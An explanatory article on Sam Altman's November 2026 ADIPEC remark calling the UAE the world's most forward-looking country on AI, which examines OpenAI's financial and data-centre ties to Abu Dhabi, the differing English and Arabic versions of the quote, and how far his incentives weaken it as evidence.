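# Sam Altman's remarks at ADIPEC 2026 on the UAE and AI adoption

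## The conference, the speaker and the Abu Dhabi institutions involved

On 2 November 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American AI company OpenAI, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the most forward-looking country in the world in artificial intelligence. The newspaper الإمارات اليوم (Emarat Al Youm) reported the remark in *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ"أوبن إيه آي": الإمارات أكثر دول العالم تطلعاً للمستقبل* (2026), an Arabic article taken from WAM, the UAE's state news agency. OpenAI signed four agreements the same day, mostly with bodies belonging to the emirate of Abu Dhabi rather than to the country as a whole.

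### ADIPEC

The Abu Dhabi International Petroleum Exhibition and Conference (ADIPEC) is an annual trade fair with a large conference. Companies show equipment and services, while ministers and chief executives give talks. The 2026 edition was the 42nd, according to الإمارات اليوم's *منصور بن زايد* (2026), and ran from 2 to 5 November at the Abu Dhabi National Exhibition Centre.

The commercial company dmg events organises ADIPEC, and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, hosts it. According to the ADIPEC website, dmg events has more than 80 events and 425,000 visitors a year, so ADIPEC would account for over half of those visitors if both figures were counted the same way.

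Some 240,000 people from 170 countries attended in 2026, and 2,260 companies exhibited across 16 halls, according to WAM's closing report, published by Gulf News as *ADIPEC 2026 seals $67 billion in deals over four days* (2026). The organiser's website gives the same number of exhibitors. *ADIPEC 2026 opens in Abu Dhabi* (Waters, 2026) reported on the first day that the participants included 54 oil and energy companies, among them ExxonMobil, Chevron, bp and TotalEnergies.

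These figures come from promoters, and the reported growth in deals does not match earlier figures. WAM put the deals at more than 50,000, worth an estimated $67 billion, and called this a 26.4% increase on 2025. But ADNOC had reported 35,000 deals worth $46 billion in its review of 2025, which would make the increase over 40% in both number and value. Attendance barely changed from the 239,709 ADNOC reported for 2025.

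ADIPEC's sessions cover AI as well as petroleum, so an AI executive was less out of place there than the event's name suggests. The *AI & Digitalisation Report*, which the organiser compiled from those sessions, links AI and energy with the slogan "AI for energy, energy for AI", which combines two separate arguments.

"AI for energy" means using AI to run oil companies' operations faster and more cheaply. One expert in the organiser's report estimated that speeding up drilling decisions by 5% would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. ADIPEC has an exhibition area for this, the AI Zone, which it says it curates with ADNOC. The zone was 20% larger in 2026 than in 2025, and Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Huawei exhibited there.

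"Energy for AI" is about demand from data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. They use a great deal of electricity, and energy producers expect to sell more because of them. JPT's *In Abu Dhabi the Oil and Gas Industry Gets a Glimpse* reports that heads of some of the largest producers said at the 2024 fair that AI was spreading faster than they had expected and raising their demand forecasts. A year later ADNOC's chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, said the world's energy industry needs $4 trillion of investment a year, partly because of data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Adnoc CEO Says AI Raises Energy Investment Needs to $4 Trillion* (2025). In January 2026 he told another Abu Dhabi conference that data centres' need for power would rise by more than 500% and that hydrocarbons would still meet 70% of energy demand, according to a press release that AAP ran as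 *The corridor to the future runs through the UAE* (2026).

Al Jaber sells oil and gas, so he has a commercial interest in these forecasts, which vary. In the organiser's report, he speaks of a fourfold increase in data centres' power use by 2040, whereas a rise of more than 500% would be more than sixfold. Still, there is little doubt that power use will rise. That gives an oil company and an AI company a reason to talk, because the oil company's gas can generate the electricity the AI company needs.

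War in Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which Gulf oil reaches the ocean. Al Jaber said in his opening address that logistics had risen from under 5% of the cost of a barrel to more than 30%. He urged the industry to adopt five remedies. One of them, "operational intelligence", was in effect a case for AI, since it meant energy systems that anticipate risks and lower the cost of each barrel. According to *Energy security, AI and supply deals take centre stage* (Rahman, 2026), the war and the growing use of AI in oil and gas dominated the four days of discussion.

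There was also a plainer reason for Altman to be on the stage. ADNOC, the host, became OpenAI's customer that day.

### OpenAI and its Abu Dhabi partners

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, which brought AI language models to the general public at the end of 2022. Altman, who had run the start-up investor Y Combinator since 2014, co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015 and remains its chief executive. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman calls off Abu Dhabi visit* (2026), and by June it had filed the first papers for a stock market listing.

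ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and is the UAE's biggest producer of crude oil. The country's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs its board. In November 2025 the board approved capital spending of $150 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to *UAE President chairs ADNOC Board of Directors meeting at Habshan Complex* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), a notice on the president's website. ADNOC has been growing faster since the UAE left OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, on 1 May 2026. Gharaibeh (2026) reported in *Adnoc to Speed Growth With $55 Billion Project Awards Post-OPEC* that the company plans to award $55 billion of projects by 2028.

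Al Jaber is managing director and group chief executive of ADNOC, the oil company, and oversees its AI purchases. He also sits in the federal cabinet as the UAE's minister of industry and advanced technology.

G42 is an Abu Dhabi group of AI and computing companies and OpenAI's main partner in the country. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, so G42 is very close to the state even though it operates as a company. Its subsidiary Inception42 signed for the group in November 2026. Inception42 appears to be a new name for an existing business. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi government was still calling its G42 partner "Inception", and G42's *Invent a Better Everyday* sets an Inception42 logo beside a description of Inception. According to that description, the company turns the group's data and computing power into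 products, with separate lines for health, climate and energy. OpenAI supplies the models, and Inception42 adapts them to a customer's business.

The other two institutions are investors. Mubadala is a sovereign wealth fund, which invests the Abu Dhabi government's money. MGX is a younger Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI. It started in 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners and Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman. MGX signed nothing with OpenAI on 2 November, but it owns part of OpenAI and part of its rival Anthropic.

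WAM, the federal government's news agency, had no part in the agreements, but much of the public information about the day comes from it. Newspapers in the UAE reprint its reports, usually with "WAM" in place of a journalist's name, so matching accounts in Gulf News and Emarat Al Youm may well come from a single report by an agency of the state that Altman was praising.

### The emirate and the federation

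The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with a hereditary ruler and its own government. Abu Dhabi is the largest and has most of the oil. The federal government handles foreign policy and defence and runs the national ministries. Each emirate keeps its own natural resources, so the country's biggest oil company belongs to Abu Dhabi rather than to the federal government.

The federal and Abu Dhabi governments share some of the same people, so outsiders easily confuse them. Sheikh Mohamed is both president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi. The ADIPEC website gives his title as president but says he is the event's patron "in his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi". Al Jaber also has roles at both levels, as a federal minister and the head of a company owned by the emirate.

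Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, crown prince of Abu Dhabi, witnessed the signing of four agreements with OpenAI on 2 November. He also chairs the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a WAM report carried by Gulf News, lists the parties. ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi government and Mubadala, all emirate bodies, each made one agreement. Only the fourth, with Inception42, is national in scope, covering government, business and education across the UAE.

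Altman's remark, by contrast, was about the country. Every department in Abu Dhabi could adopt AI without any office in Sharjah or Fujairah doing so, and ADNOC's purchases are evidence about that company. Abu Dhabi is a large enough part of the UAE that its choices affect national adoption. But evidence from the emirate supports a claim about the UAE only to the extent that the rest of the country is similar or the measure used covers everyone.

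### What "forward-looking" can mean

AI adoption is the use of AI by people, companies or public bodies. It is different from building AI models, and a country can be good at either without the other. For example, office workers may use ChatGPT all day in a country that trains no models of its own.

"Forward-looking" is less specific than "adopting". Someone who calls a country forward-looking on AI could mean its plans, its spending or what its people actually do, and different evidence applies to each.

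Intention is the easiest to show, since a government need only announce a goal. Abu Dhabi has a striking one. In February 2026 the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2026) described its ambition to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027, and announced a partnership with Inception to put AI into back-office work, starting with procurement and staffing. A target with a date is worth more than a slogan, because people can check it when the date comes. Until then it is evidence of what officials want. (It is also an emirate's target, not the federation's.)

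Spending is harder to fake, because governments and companies do not commit to large construction projects unless they expect AI to matter. The biggest example in the UAE is Stargate UAE, a data centre complex in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* put its size at one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, with the first fifth due to start up in 2026. Still, spending is only loosely linked to adoption, since a data centre in Abu Dhabi can serve users in India or Europe, and one in Texas can serve users in Dubai. A country's computing capacity is a good indication of its plans and its access to electricity and chips, but a much weaker indication of how many of its residents use AI.

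Strictly speaking, "adoption" means actual use, and measuring it requires a survey or a company's usage records. A headline that Gulf News ran beside its report of the signing ranked the UAE first in the world, with 70.1% of its working-age population using AI. That figure covers all seven emirates, unlike the agreements with Abu Dhabi. It also gives the same weight to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe as to an engineer who uses one for most of a day's work. And it doesn't count companies and government offices, which can be far behind their employees in adopting AI, or ahead of them.

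## What Altman had said about the UAE, and OpenAI's ties there, from 2024 to October 2026

Altman had praised the UAE in public since at least February 2024, and more warmly as OpenAI's business there grew. Between then and ADIPEC, Abu Dhabi became a big investor in OpenAI and the site of its first data centre project outside the United States.

### The "regulatory sandbox" of February 2024

On 13 February 2024 Altman spoke by video with Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, at the World Governments Summit, an annual conference in Dubai. He suggested that the country could become the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*). The term comes from financial regulation, where a regulator lets firms try a new product on a small scale and watches what happens before it writes general rules.

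Altman said, "It's very hard to get all the regulatory ideas right in a vacuum." He suggested that a contained place could test future AI systems early, see what went wrong and right, and make rules from that experience. He also thought the UAE was well placed to lead the creation of a global AI watchdog, according to Circuit's *Sam Altman: UAE could lead the formation of a global AI watchdog*. He and Al Olama had both previously proposed such a body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.

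These remarks were about what the UAE might do on regulation. Altman said it "would be set up to be a leader" in talks on global rules "for a bunch of reasons", which he did not give. None of the published quotations concern how much Emirati people or companies were using AI.

Newman noted that Altman was already courting Middle Eastern investors for a plan to make AI chips. According to Circuit, he hoped to raise trillions of dollars. G42 was already an OpenAI partner. The day before Altman's appearance, G42's chief executive had told Bloomberg that the company would scale back its presence in China to satisfy the US government. That concession mattered later because the best AI chips are American designs and the US government decides who may import them.

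### Stargate UAE and the American chips

OpenAI's business ties with the UAE grew much bigger in May 2025. During a visit to Abu Dhabi, President Trump joined Sheikh Mohamed at the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, the largest outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later, OpenAI announced that the first gigawatt would be Stargate UAE. Stargate is OpenAI's data centre programme, which it had started in the United States that January. The UAE was also the first partner in OpenAI for Countries, through which OpenAI helps governments build their own AI capacity.

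Khazna, a G42 company, is building the centre, which will use Nvidia chips and which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. At a conference in October 2025, a G42 executive said his group was building and owning "much of the physical infrastructure", so a good part of the capital at risk is Emirati rather than OpenAI's. Reuters put the cost of the 1-gigawatt cluster at $30 billion. Semafor gave the same figure for the whole 5-gigawatt campus, which would be a fifth as much per gigawatt.

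In return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters article published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). OpenAI therefore stood to gain both computing capacity in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in its American projects.

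The project depends on export licences, which American companies need to ship advanced AI chips to certain countries. The US government had earlier restricted exports of advanced technology to the UAE because of the country's closeness to China, The New Arab reported when the project began. It has since approved exports of advanced chips to G42, according to UAE Preferred, a promotional site. But chips wear out and have to be replaced with newer ones, so a project of this size needs the US government's goodwill for years. OpenAI and the UAE therefore both benefit when Americans see the country as a responsible partner in AI, and Altman's praise encourages that view whether or not he intends it to.

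The project has been slower than planned. G42 expected the full gigawatt to take three years, which would mean late 2028, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The first 200 megawatts were due in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). When that report was published, builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first phase would come online "very soon".

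OpenAI's largest project in the UAE seems to have missed its third-quarter start. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still listed the project's 200 megawatts as expected during 2026. A press release of 17 November, carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described them as "supposed to be live this year". No start appears to have been announced by early December, so the project was probably not yet running when Altman spoke at ADIPEC.

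War is one likely cause of the delay, though nobody has publicly blamed it. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map, naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising its plans. The first gigawatt would go ahead with some protection against drones and missiles, but the other four would probably be spread over several sites across the country. Officials were considering putting some of the buildings underground, and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI said it was making "good progress".

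Supplying electricity is another difficulty. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

It is also unclear how much of the capacity would go to people in the UAE. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. OpenAI pointed to the area within 2,000 miles, which holds up to half the world's population. UAE Preferred described the centre as dedicated to American companies. The centre could serve all three uses, but only the one Ellison described would be adoption by the UAE.

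### ChatGPT for the whole country

In May 2025, OpenAI made another promise, which news outlets soon exaggerated. It wrote that under the partnership, the UAE would become "the first country in the world to enable ChatGPT nationwide", and explained this only as giving people across the country the ability to use its technology. People in the UAE could already use ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell what the promise added. OpenAI did not mention prices in the announcement, or ChatGPT Plus, the subscription that then cost $20 a month.

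Several outlets nonetheless reported that every resident would get Plus for free. The Dubai newspaper Khaleej Times (2025) found that these outlets had cited no direct source. On 28 May, Emirates 24|7's *No Free ChatGPT Plus Subscriptions in the UAE* (2025) reported that, according to OpenAI, the agreement did not include free individual subscriptions. The German technology site heise online called the story an apparent hoax in *ChatGPT Plus for everyone*.

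The claim as most people read it, that everyone in the UAE would get ChatGPT Plus for free, was wrong, but "hoax" may be too harsh. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* relays an account of the deal in which OpenAI said "an enhanced version of ChatGPT" would be free nationwide. If OpenAI did tell reporters that, they had some reason to expect more than the ordinary free service, and their mistake was to assume that "enhanced" meant Plus.

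The mistake matters for Altman's later remark because a government that bought subscriptions for its whole population could quickly raise the number of AI users, and a high ranking would partly reflect that purchase. There is no good evidence that the UAE did this, so its high rates of AI use need another explanation.

### Praise in the autumn of 2025

Altman visited Abu Dhabi in September 2025. On Friday the 26th, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, named after the UAE's president, gave him its first honorary doctorate. The next day he met Sheikh Mohamed at a palace in the city, with Sheikh Khaled and Sheikh Tahnoon also present. The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed receives OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reported that he "commended the UAE's AI vision and its global partnerships", using the wording of the state news agency, WAM, rather than a quotation from Altman.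 A guest at such a meeting would be expected to offer praise, and this praise is too general to test.

Two and a half weeks later, on 14 October, Altman spoke by video to GITEX, a large technology fair in Dubai, in a conversation with G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. "The UAE's leadership on this has been incredible to see," he said, according to GITEX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman & G42 Group CEO Peng Xiao discuss future* (2025). He said he hoped others would follow the example of a "forward-thinking country" that had chosen to "really embrace AI", and that OpenAI was honoured to be a partner.

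This is a weaker version of what he would say at ADIPEC a year later. At GITEX he called the UAE a forward-thinking country but did not rank it against others. He explained that every country would need an AI strategy and that its leaders should make it a top priority, so he was mostly praising the government's attitude. Peng made the same case more bluntly, saying that a government that wanted to be "AI-native" had to put AI among its top three priorities, and perhaps first.

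In the same conversation, Altman said he wanted to make AI "abundant and cheap", and that the way to avoid a divide between countries was to make it available everywhere and teach people to use it, as Dayanand reported in *Sam Altman and Peng Xiao say the real AI divide is about access, not algorithms*. He called the UAE "a wonderful partner for showing the world what's possible here". But in the published accounts, he did not say how many people in the UAE were using AI, or for what.

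Altman praised the UAE in a programme of talks that G42, his main Emirati partner, ran with the fair's organiser. The organiser's press release is the fullest record of what he said.

### The cancelled visit, the listing and the new money

In March 2026 MGX co-led a funding round in which OpenAI raised $122 billion, a record for Silicon Valley. MGX had also invested in Anthropic and xAI.

Altman planned to return to Abu Dhabi in mid-June to meet executives from Mubadala, G42, MGX and ADNOC, but cancelled the visit. Semafor broke the story on 12 June, citing a person with direct knowledge of the matter. It wrote that it was "unclear why he canceled", but mentioned that the war in Iran had put the region on edge and made the visit uncertain from the start, and that OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing had become public that week. It also noted that Wall Street executives had kept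 travelling to Abu Dhabi during the war, while Silicon Valley's leaders had mostly stayed away.

Mubadala, ADNOC and a G42 subsidiary signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Some of these agreements may have been in preparation by June, but OpenAI did so much business with the three that the overlap could be a coincidence.

The listing slipped as well. In June OpenAI had indicated that it could list as early as September. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027. In a September interview, Altman said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" and gave safety work as a reason, according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. On 4 November, two days after Altman's appearance at ADIPEC, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027, according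 to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. By 1 December the expected date was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Until it goes public, OpenAI has to raise money privately. By July it had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. In the autumn it set out to raise up to $30 billion more, and by 5 October it was in talks with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. Some investors thought the price too high, and OpenAI lowered its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

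Altman called the UAE the world's most forward-looking country in AI on 2 November, an awkward time because OpenAI was raising money from UAE investors. On 22 October, OpenAI had told investors that it wanted signatures by 30 October, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. UAE investors were leading the round with Coatue, an American fund, and OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE. The first $11 billion came in on 6 November, with MGX among the investors, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

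The Emirati share was probably large. A group of UAE investors that included MGX expected to be the round's biggest backer, investing billions of dollars, while Coatue and the Japanese group SoftBank were each discussing hundreds of millions, according to TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, a Chinese news brief. By then OpenAI had cut the round to $20 billion at most. Even the full $20 billion would buy only about 1.6% of the company, so the round gives no investor control. But investor interest had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, which made a willing investor more valuable to the company.

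### Interest, sincerity and accuracy

By the time Altman praised the UAE at ADIPEC, its funds were about to put money into OpenAI, its leading AI group was building a data centre for the company, and its biggest oil producer was becoming a customer. These ties gave him strong reasons to speak well of the country.

His praise is therefore weak evidence. A statement should change a listener's mind only to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. To use invented numbers, suppose Altman would call the UAE the world's leader 95% of the time if it were, and 75% of the time if it were only one of several keen countries. A listener who thought the claim 50% likely should then move to about 56%. If a researcher with nothing to gain would make the same claim 60% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, a listener who also started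 at 50% should move to about 92%.

The 75% is a guess, but praise does seem to be normal among companies doing business in the UAE. When Stargate UAE began, the heads of two partner companies praised the country. Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke of its "bold vision", and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son called it the first nation outside America to embrace the platform, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

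Even weak evidence supports a claim, so the listener in the example still becomes slightly more confident. Who invests in OpenAI doesn't determine the UAE's rate of AI use, so it would be a mistake to conclude, as people often do, that a claim must be false because the speaker has money at stake.

The deals also don't show that Altman was insincere. A government that is unusually keen on AI will invest in AI companies, build data centres and buy software, and it will also impress the head of an AI company, so the UAE's enthusiasm could explain both the deals and the praise. If the UAE really is ahead of other countries, one would expect OpenAI to do a lot of business there.

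He could also be sincere and mistaken. The people he is known to have met or shared a stage with are the president, the national security adviser, the minister for AI and the head of G42, who are about as committed to AI as anyone in the country. Someone who knows the UAE through them could easily overrate how far everyone else there has got. (On the other hand, OpenAI has its own records of how much people in each country use ChatGPT, so Altman may know things about the UAE that outsiders don't.)

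His earlier statements don't show which of these is right. He was already looking for Gulf investors in February 2024, so even then he had something to gain from praising the region. Since then he has gone from saying what the UAE could become, to calling it an example, to ranking it first. His praise could have grown this way because he was flattering an increasingly important partner, or because the country had done more with AI each year.

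Altman also had some reason not to praise the UAE. Cerebras, an American chipmaker, listed on the stock market in May 2026 after a delay because US regulators saw its close ties to G42 as a possible national security concern. OpenAI was preparing to go public in 2027, which gave it some reason not to draw attention to its dependence on Abu Dhabi, but Altman drew attention to it at ADIPEC anyway. That might mean that he believes what he says about the UAE, or just that $20 billion was the more urgent problem.

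## What Altman said on stage on 2 November 2026

Altman spoke at ADIPEC's opening ceremony on the morning of 2 November. Al Jaber gave the keynote, a signing followed, and then Altman gave a speech and an interview, according to IT Business Net's *What Abu Dhabi Heard When Sam Altman Said One Word About Energy* (2026), a commentary that a Hong Kong newswire sent out three days later. Mina Al-Oraibi, editor-in-chief of The National, an English-language newspaper in Abu Dhabi, interviewed him. The organiser, dmg events, gave Altman joint billing with Al Jaber in the title of its press release, *HE Dr Sultan Al Jaber and Sam Altman highlight energy, AI* (2026).

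A video of the session exists, since the photograph in The National's report, Gnana's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026), is credited to "Adipec / YouTube". No transcript appears to be public, and it isn't clear whether Altman praised the UAE in his speech or in answer to a question, which matters because praise he volunteered would count for more.

### The remark in English and Arabic

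The only published English version of Altman's remarks seems to be the one in IT Business Net. Altman said he thought the UAE had "consistently been the most forward-looking country in the world for AI adoption" since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. He added that "this is a country that has decided to go all in on AI".

The quotation is probably close to what Altman said, though a newswire commentary isn't an ideal source. This one makes at least one mistake, calling the UAE an OPEC producer six months after the country left. But its other quotations from Altman closely match an Arabic account of the session published that day, including the detail about robots assembling servers. The English quotation also contains the word "consistently", which is missing from WAM's Arabic summary of the remark, so it is unlikely to have been translated from WAM.

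If so, he made a bigger claim than the headlines suggest. He put the UAE first for the whole four years since ChatGPT came out, so he is wrong if any other country was ahead at any point in that time. At GITEX a year earlier, he had only called the UAE a "forward-thinking country". He supported the 2026 claim with something the country "decided", which shows intention rather than use.

WAM also reported that Altman ranked the UAE first, but it broadened the ranking from AI adoption to AI in general. In its Arabic report, which الإمارات اليوم (Emarat Al Youm) printed, Altman describes the UAE as the most forward-looking country "in the field of artificial intelligence". That field includes building models and designing chips, and Altman doesn't seem to have claimed that the UAE is ahead of the United States and China in those areas. Al Ittihad's *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ«أوبن إيه آي»* (2026) opens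 with almost the same sentence as WAM's report, so the Abu Dhabi daily was very likely reprinting it.

*سام ألتمان من أبوظبي* (2026), published in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, is the fullest account of the session in any language. It also describes Altman praising the UAE's adoption of AI, but has him calling the country "among" the most forward-looking rather than the most forward-looking. In Arabic the difference is one short word, *min*, which a translator working quickly could easily add or drop.

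The word "among" makes the claim much weaker. Al Bayan's version, "among the most", would be true even if the UAE ranked tenth out of nearly 200 countries. It is almost certainly true, and few people who follow the subject would dispute it, but it is not very informative. WAM's version, "the most", is much harder to defend because it is false if even one country is ahead.

Altman probably said "the most". The English quotation and WAM's report agree on this, and they appear to be independent. Only Al Bayan has the softer version. A UAE newspaper had no obvious reason to tone down praise of the UAE, so the difference seems more likely to be a translation error than a correction.

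None of the published versions of the remark has him mentioning government or business. He spoke of "a country".

### The written statement and the reasons he gave

Altman did name both sectors in a written statement the same day. He said that Abu Dhabi and the UAE were setting "a bold, global standard for AI integration across both the public and private sectors", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. The purpose, he said, was to make sure that AI's benefits reach everyone.

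This is a safer claim than the one he made on stage, because several countries can set a standard at once without any of them being ahead of the rest. The statement also names Abu Dhabi before the UAE, which suits a day when most of the Emirati signatories belonged to Abu Dhabi. It resembles the official account of Altman's meeting with the crown prince. According to WAM's summary, which Gulf News carried, the two discussed Abu Dhabi's progress in bringing AI into government services and key economic sectors. Press offices usually draft such statements and clear them with the partner, so the text is better evidence of what OpenAI and Abu Dhabi were happy to publish than of what Altman thinks.

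Altman's reason for the stage remark was that the UAE went "all in" when ChatGPT appeared. Al Bayan reports that he also cited partnerships with Emirati institutions, which he said make it possible to build large-scale applications that combine advanced technology, infrastructure and specialist expertise.

The point about partnerships does little to support a ranking, though it explains why OpenAI likes working in the UAE. Another country's people and companies could use AI more even if its institutions made worse partners. The early commitment is a better reason, because a country that starts sooner has more time to spread the technology, but it doesn't guarantee a lead four years later. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so if anything Altman dated its enthusiasm too late. He cites no figures on use in the UAE in the published accounts.

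Altman's view of how governments should treat AI helps to explain the remark. In September 2026 he told representatives of the G20 economies that keeping AI out of a country would be about as bad an idea as keeping out electricity a century ago. Governments could regulate AI in different ways, and could build data centres or rent them, but using the technology was "not negotiable", according to Prokerala's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026). Someone who believes this will tend to rate countries by how readily they accept AI. The UAE, which embraced it early and loudly, does very well by that standard, while a government that held AI back from schools or courts until it had better evidence would do badly, even if it turned out to be right.

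### A "new renaissance" and 10,000 agents

Altman spent most of the session on what AI can do rather than on the UAE. He said that calling AI a new industrial revolution was accurate but left out much of its potential, and that "a new renaissance" was closer. He meant that one person can now talk through a wide range of ideas and problems with an AI system and come away with advanced solutions or new products.

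Altman said that tools such as ChatGPT were helping people work more efficiently, and that some people had started treating AI as a colleague or teammate. But he said scientific discovery excited him more. He said that in the past few months AI systems had begun to solve mathematical problems that people had not been able to solve, and he expected the same abilities to spread to the other sciences and to the hard problems of producing energy.

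Altman said OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, according to a report in The National cited by EconoTimes in *Altman Says People Must Retain Control as OpenAI Expands UAE AI Deals* (2026). The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI's September 2026 result was on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether the equations can break down. The institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that evaluating the result for the prize would take time. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the money.

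Altman also described an experiment in which 10,000 AI agents worked together for four days with no hierarchy or central management. The agents explored different routes, passed on what they found, learned from one another and chose their own next tasks. If all of them ran the whole time, they did a combined 40,000 days of work, or about 110 years.

This was very likely the Navier–Stokes run, since OpenAI said in September that it also used about 10,000 agents for that result. But Al Bayan doesn't name the problem the agents were working on, and EconoTimes doesn't say how long the Navier–Stokes run lasted, so the number of agents is the only detail that links the two. OpenAI could have used teams of that size more than once.

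Altman then turned from mathematics to energy. He told the audience of energy companies that advanced models could now, for the first time, make a real difference to how much energy the world has and how efficiently it produces it. He mentioned new materials and better turbine designs, and said this was one reason he was enthusiastic about working with ADNOC.

He may well be right about this in the long run, but it is the weakest part of his argument. Mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, but a new alloy has to survive heat and pressure and a new turbine has to run for years, so progress on alloys and turbines depends on laboratories and test sites as well as good ideas. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem also does not give engineers a better turbine, since they have long designed turbines with approximate solutions to the same equations.

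### Who should be in control

The National took its headline from Altman's comments on human control. He said that people must keep control over AI's future as its capabilities grow, and that there was "no room for debate" on this. Al Bayan similarly reports him saying that AI should serve people and should not replace them or acquire the authority to make decisions. He added that AI companies have to prove they can prevent serious accidents and keep their systems' behaviour in line with human values and goals.

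That is compatible with 10,000 agents choosing their own tasks, because people can choose the goal, restrict what the agents have access to and check the result without directing each step. Mathematics suits this arrangement well because a faulty proof does no damage before someone checks it. The arrangement is riskier in an oilfield, where an agent's bad decision could ruin a well before anyone reviewed it. Al Jaber made a related point from the same stage: "Systems don't carry responsibility, people do."

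Altman's principle also doesn't specify which people should be in control. A government would satisfy it if officials approved everything an AI system did, even if citizens had no say.

On 25 November, three weeks after Altman's remarks, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman again argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Altman's position was the same as in Abu Dhabi, so he hadn't simply been telling his audience there what it wanted to hear. But it was an easy position to take,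 and by late November it also helped him by making a competitor look bad.

### Energy as the main constraint

When asked to name the one challenge he faced, Altman answered, "Energy." He said OpenAI could bring down almost every other cost, as its models became more efficient and robots improved chip factories and assembled data-centre server racks. But "atoms are still atoms", he said, and he expected the physical supply of power to be the dominant factor in what AI costs and how much of it people can have.

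IT Business Net's commentary points out that Altman was speaking as a buyer. In the capital of an oil producer, he named energy as the thing he most needed to buy, which was welcome to his hosts and a fair description of his costs. The commentary quotes figures from the International Energy Agency, whose members are mostly rich energy-importing countries. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and the agency expects them to use about 950 by 2030. That would be growth of about 14% a year, which is very fast for electricity. But 950 terawatt-hours would be only about 3% of world demand, so AI isn't about to cause a worldwide power shortage. The difficulty is more likely to be getting a lot of electricity to particular sites quickly.

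Altman said the AI industry had spent years talking about what it needed from the energy industry, and that it was time to return the favour. He set a goal of adding more to the world's energy supply than data centres consume.

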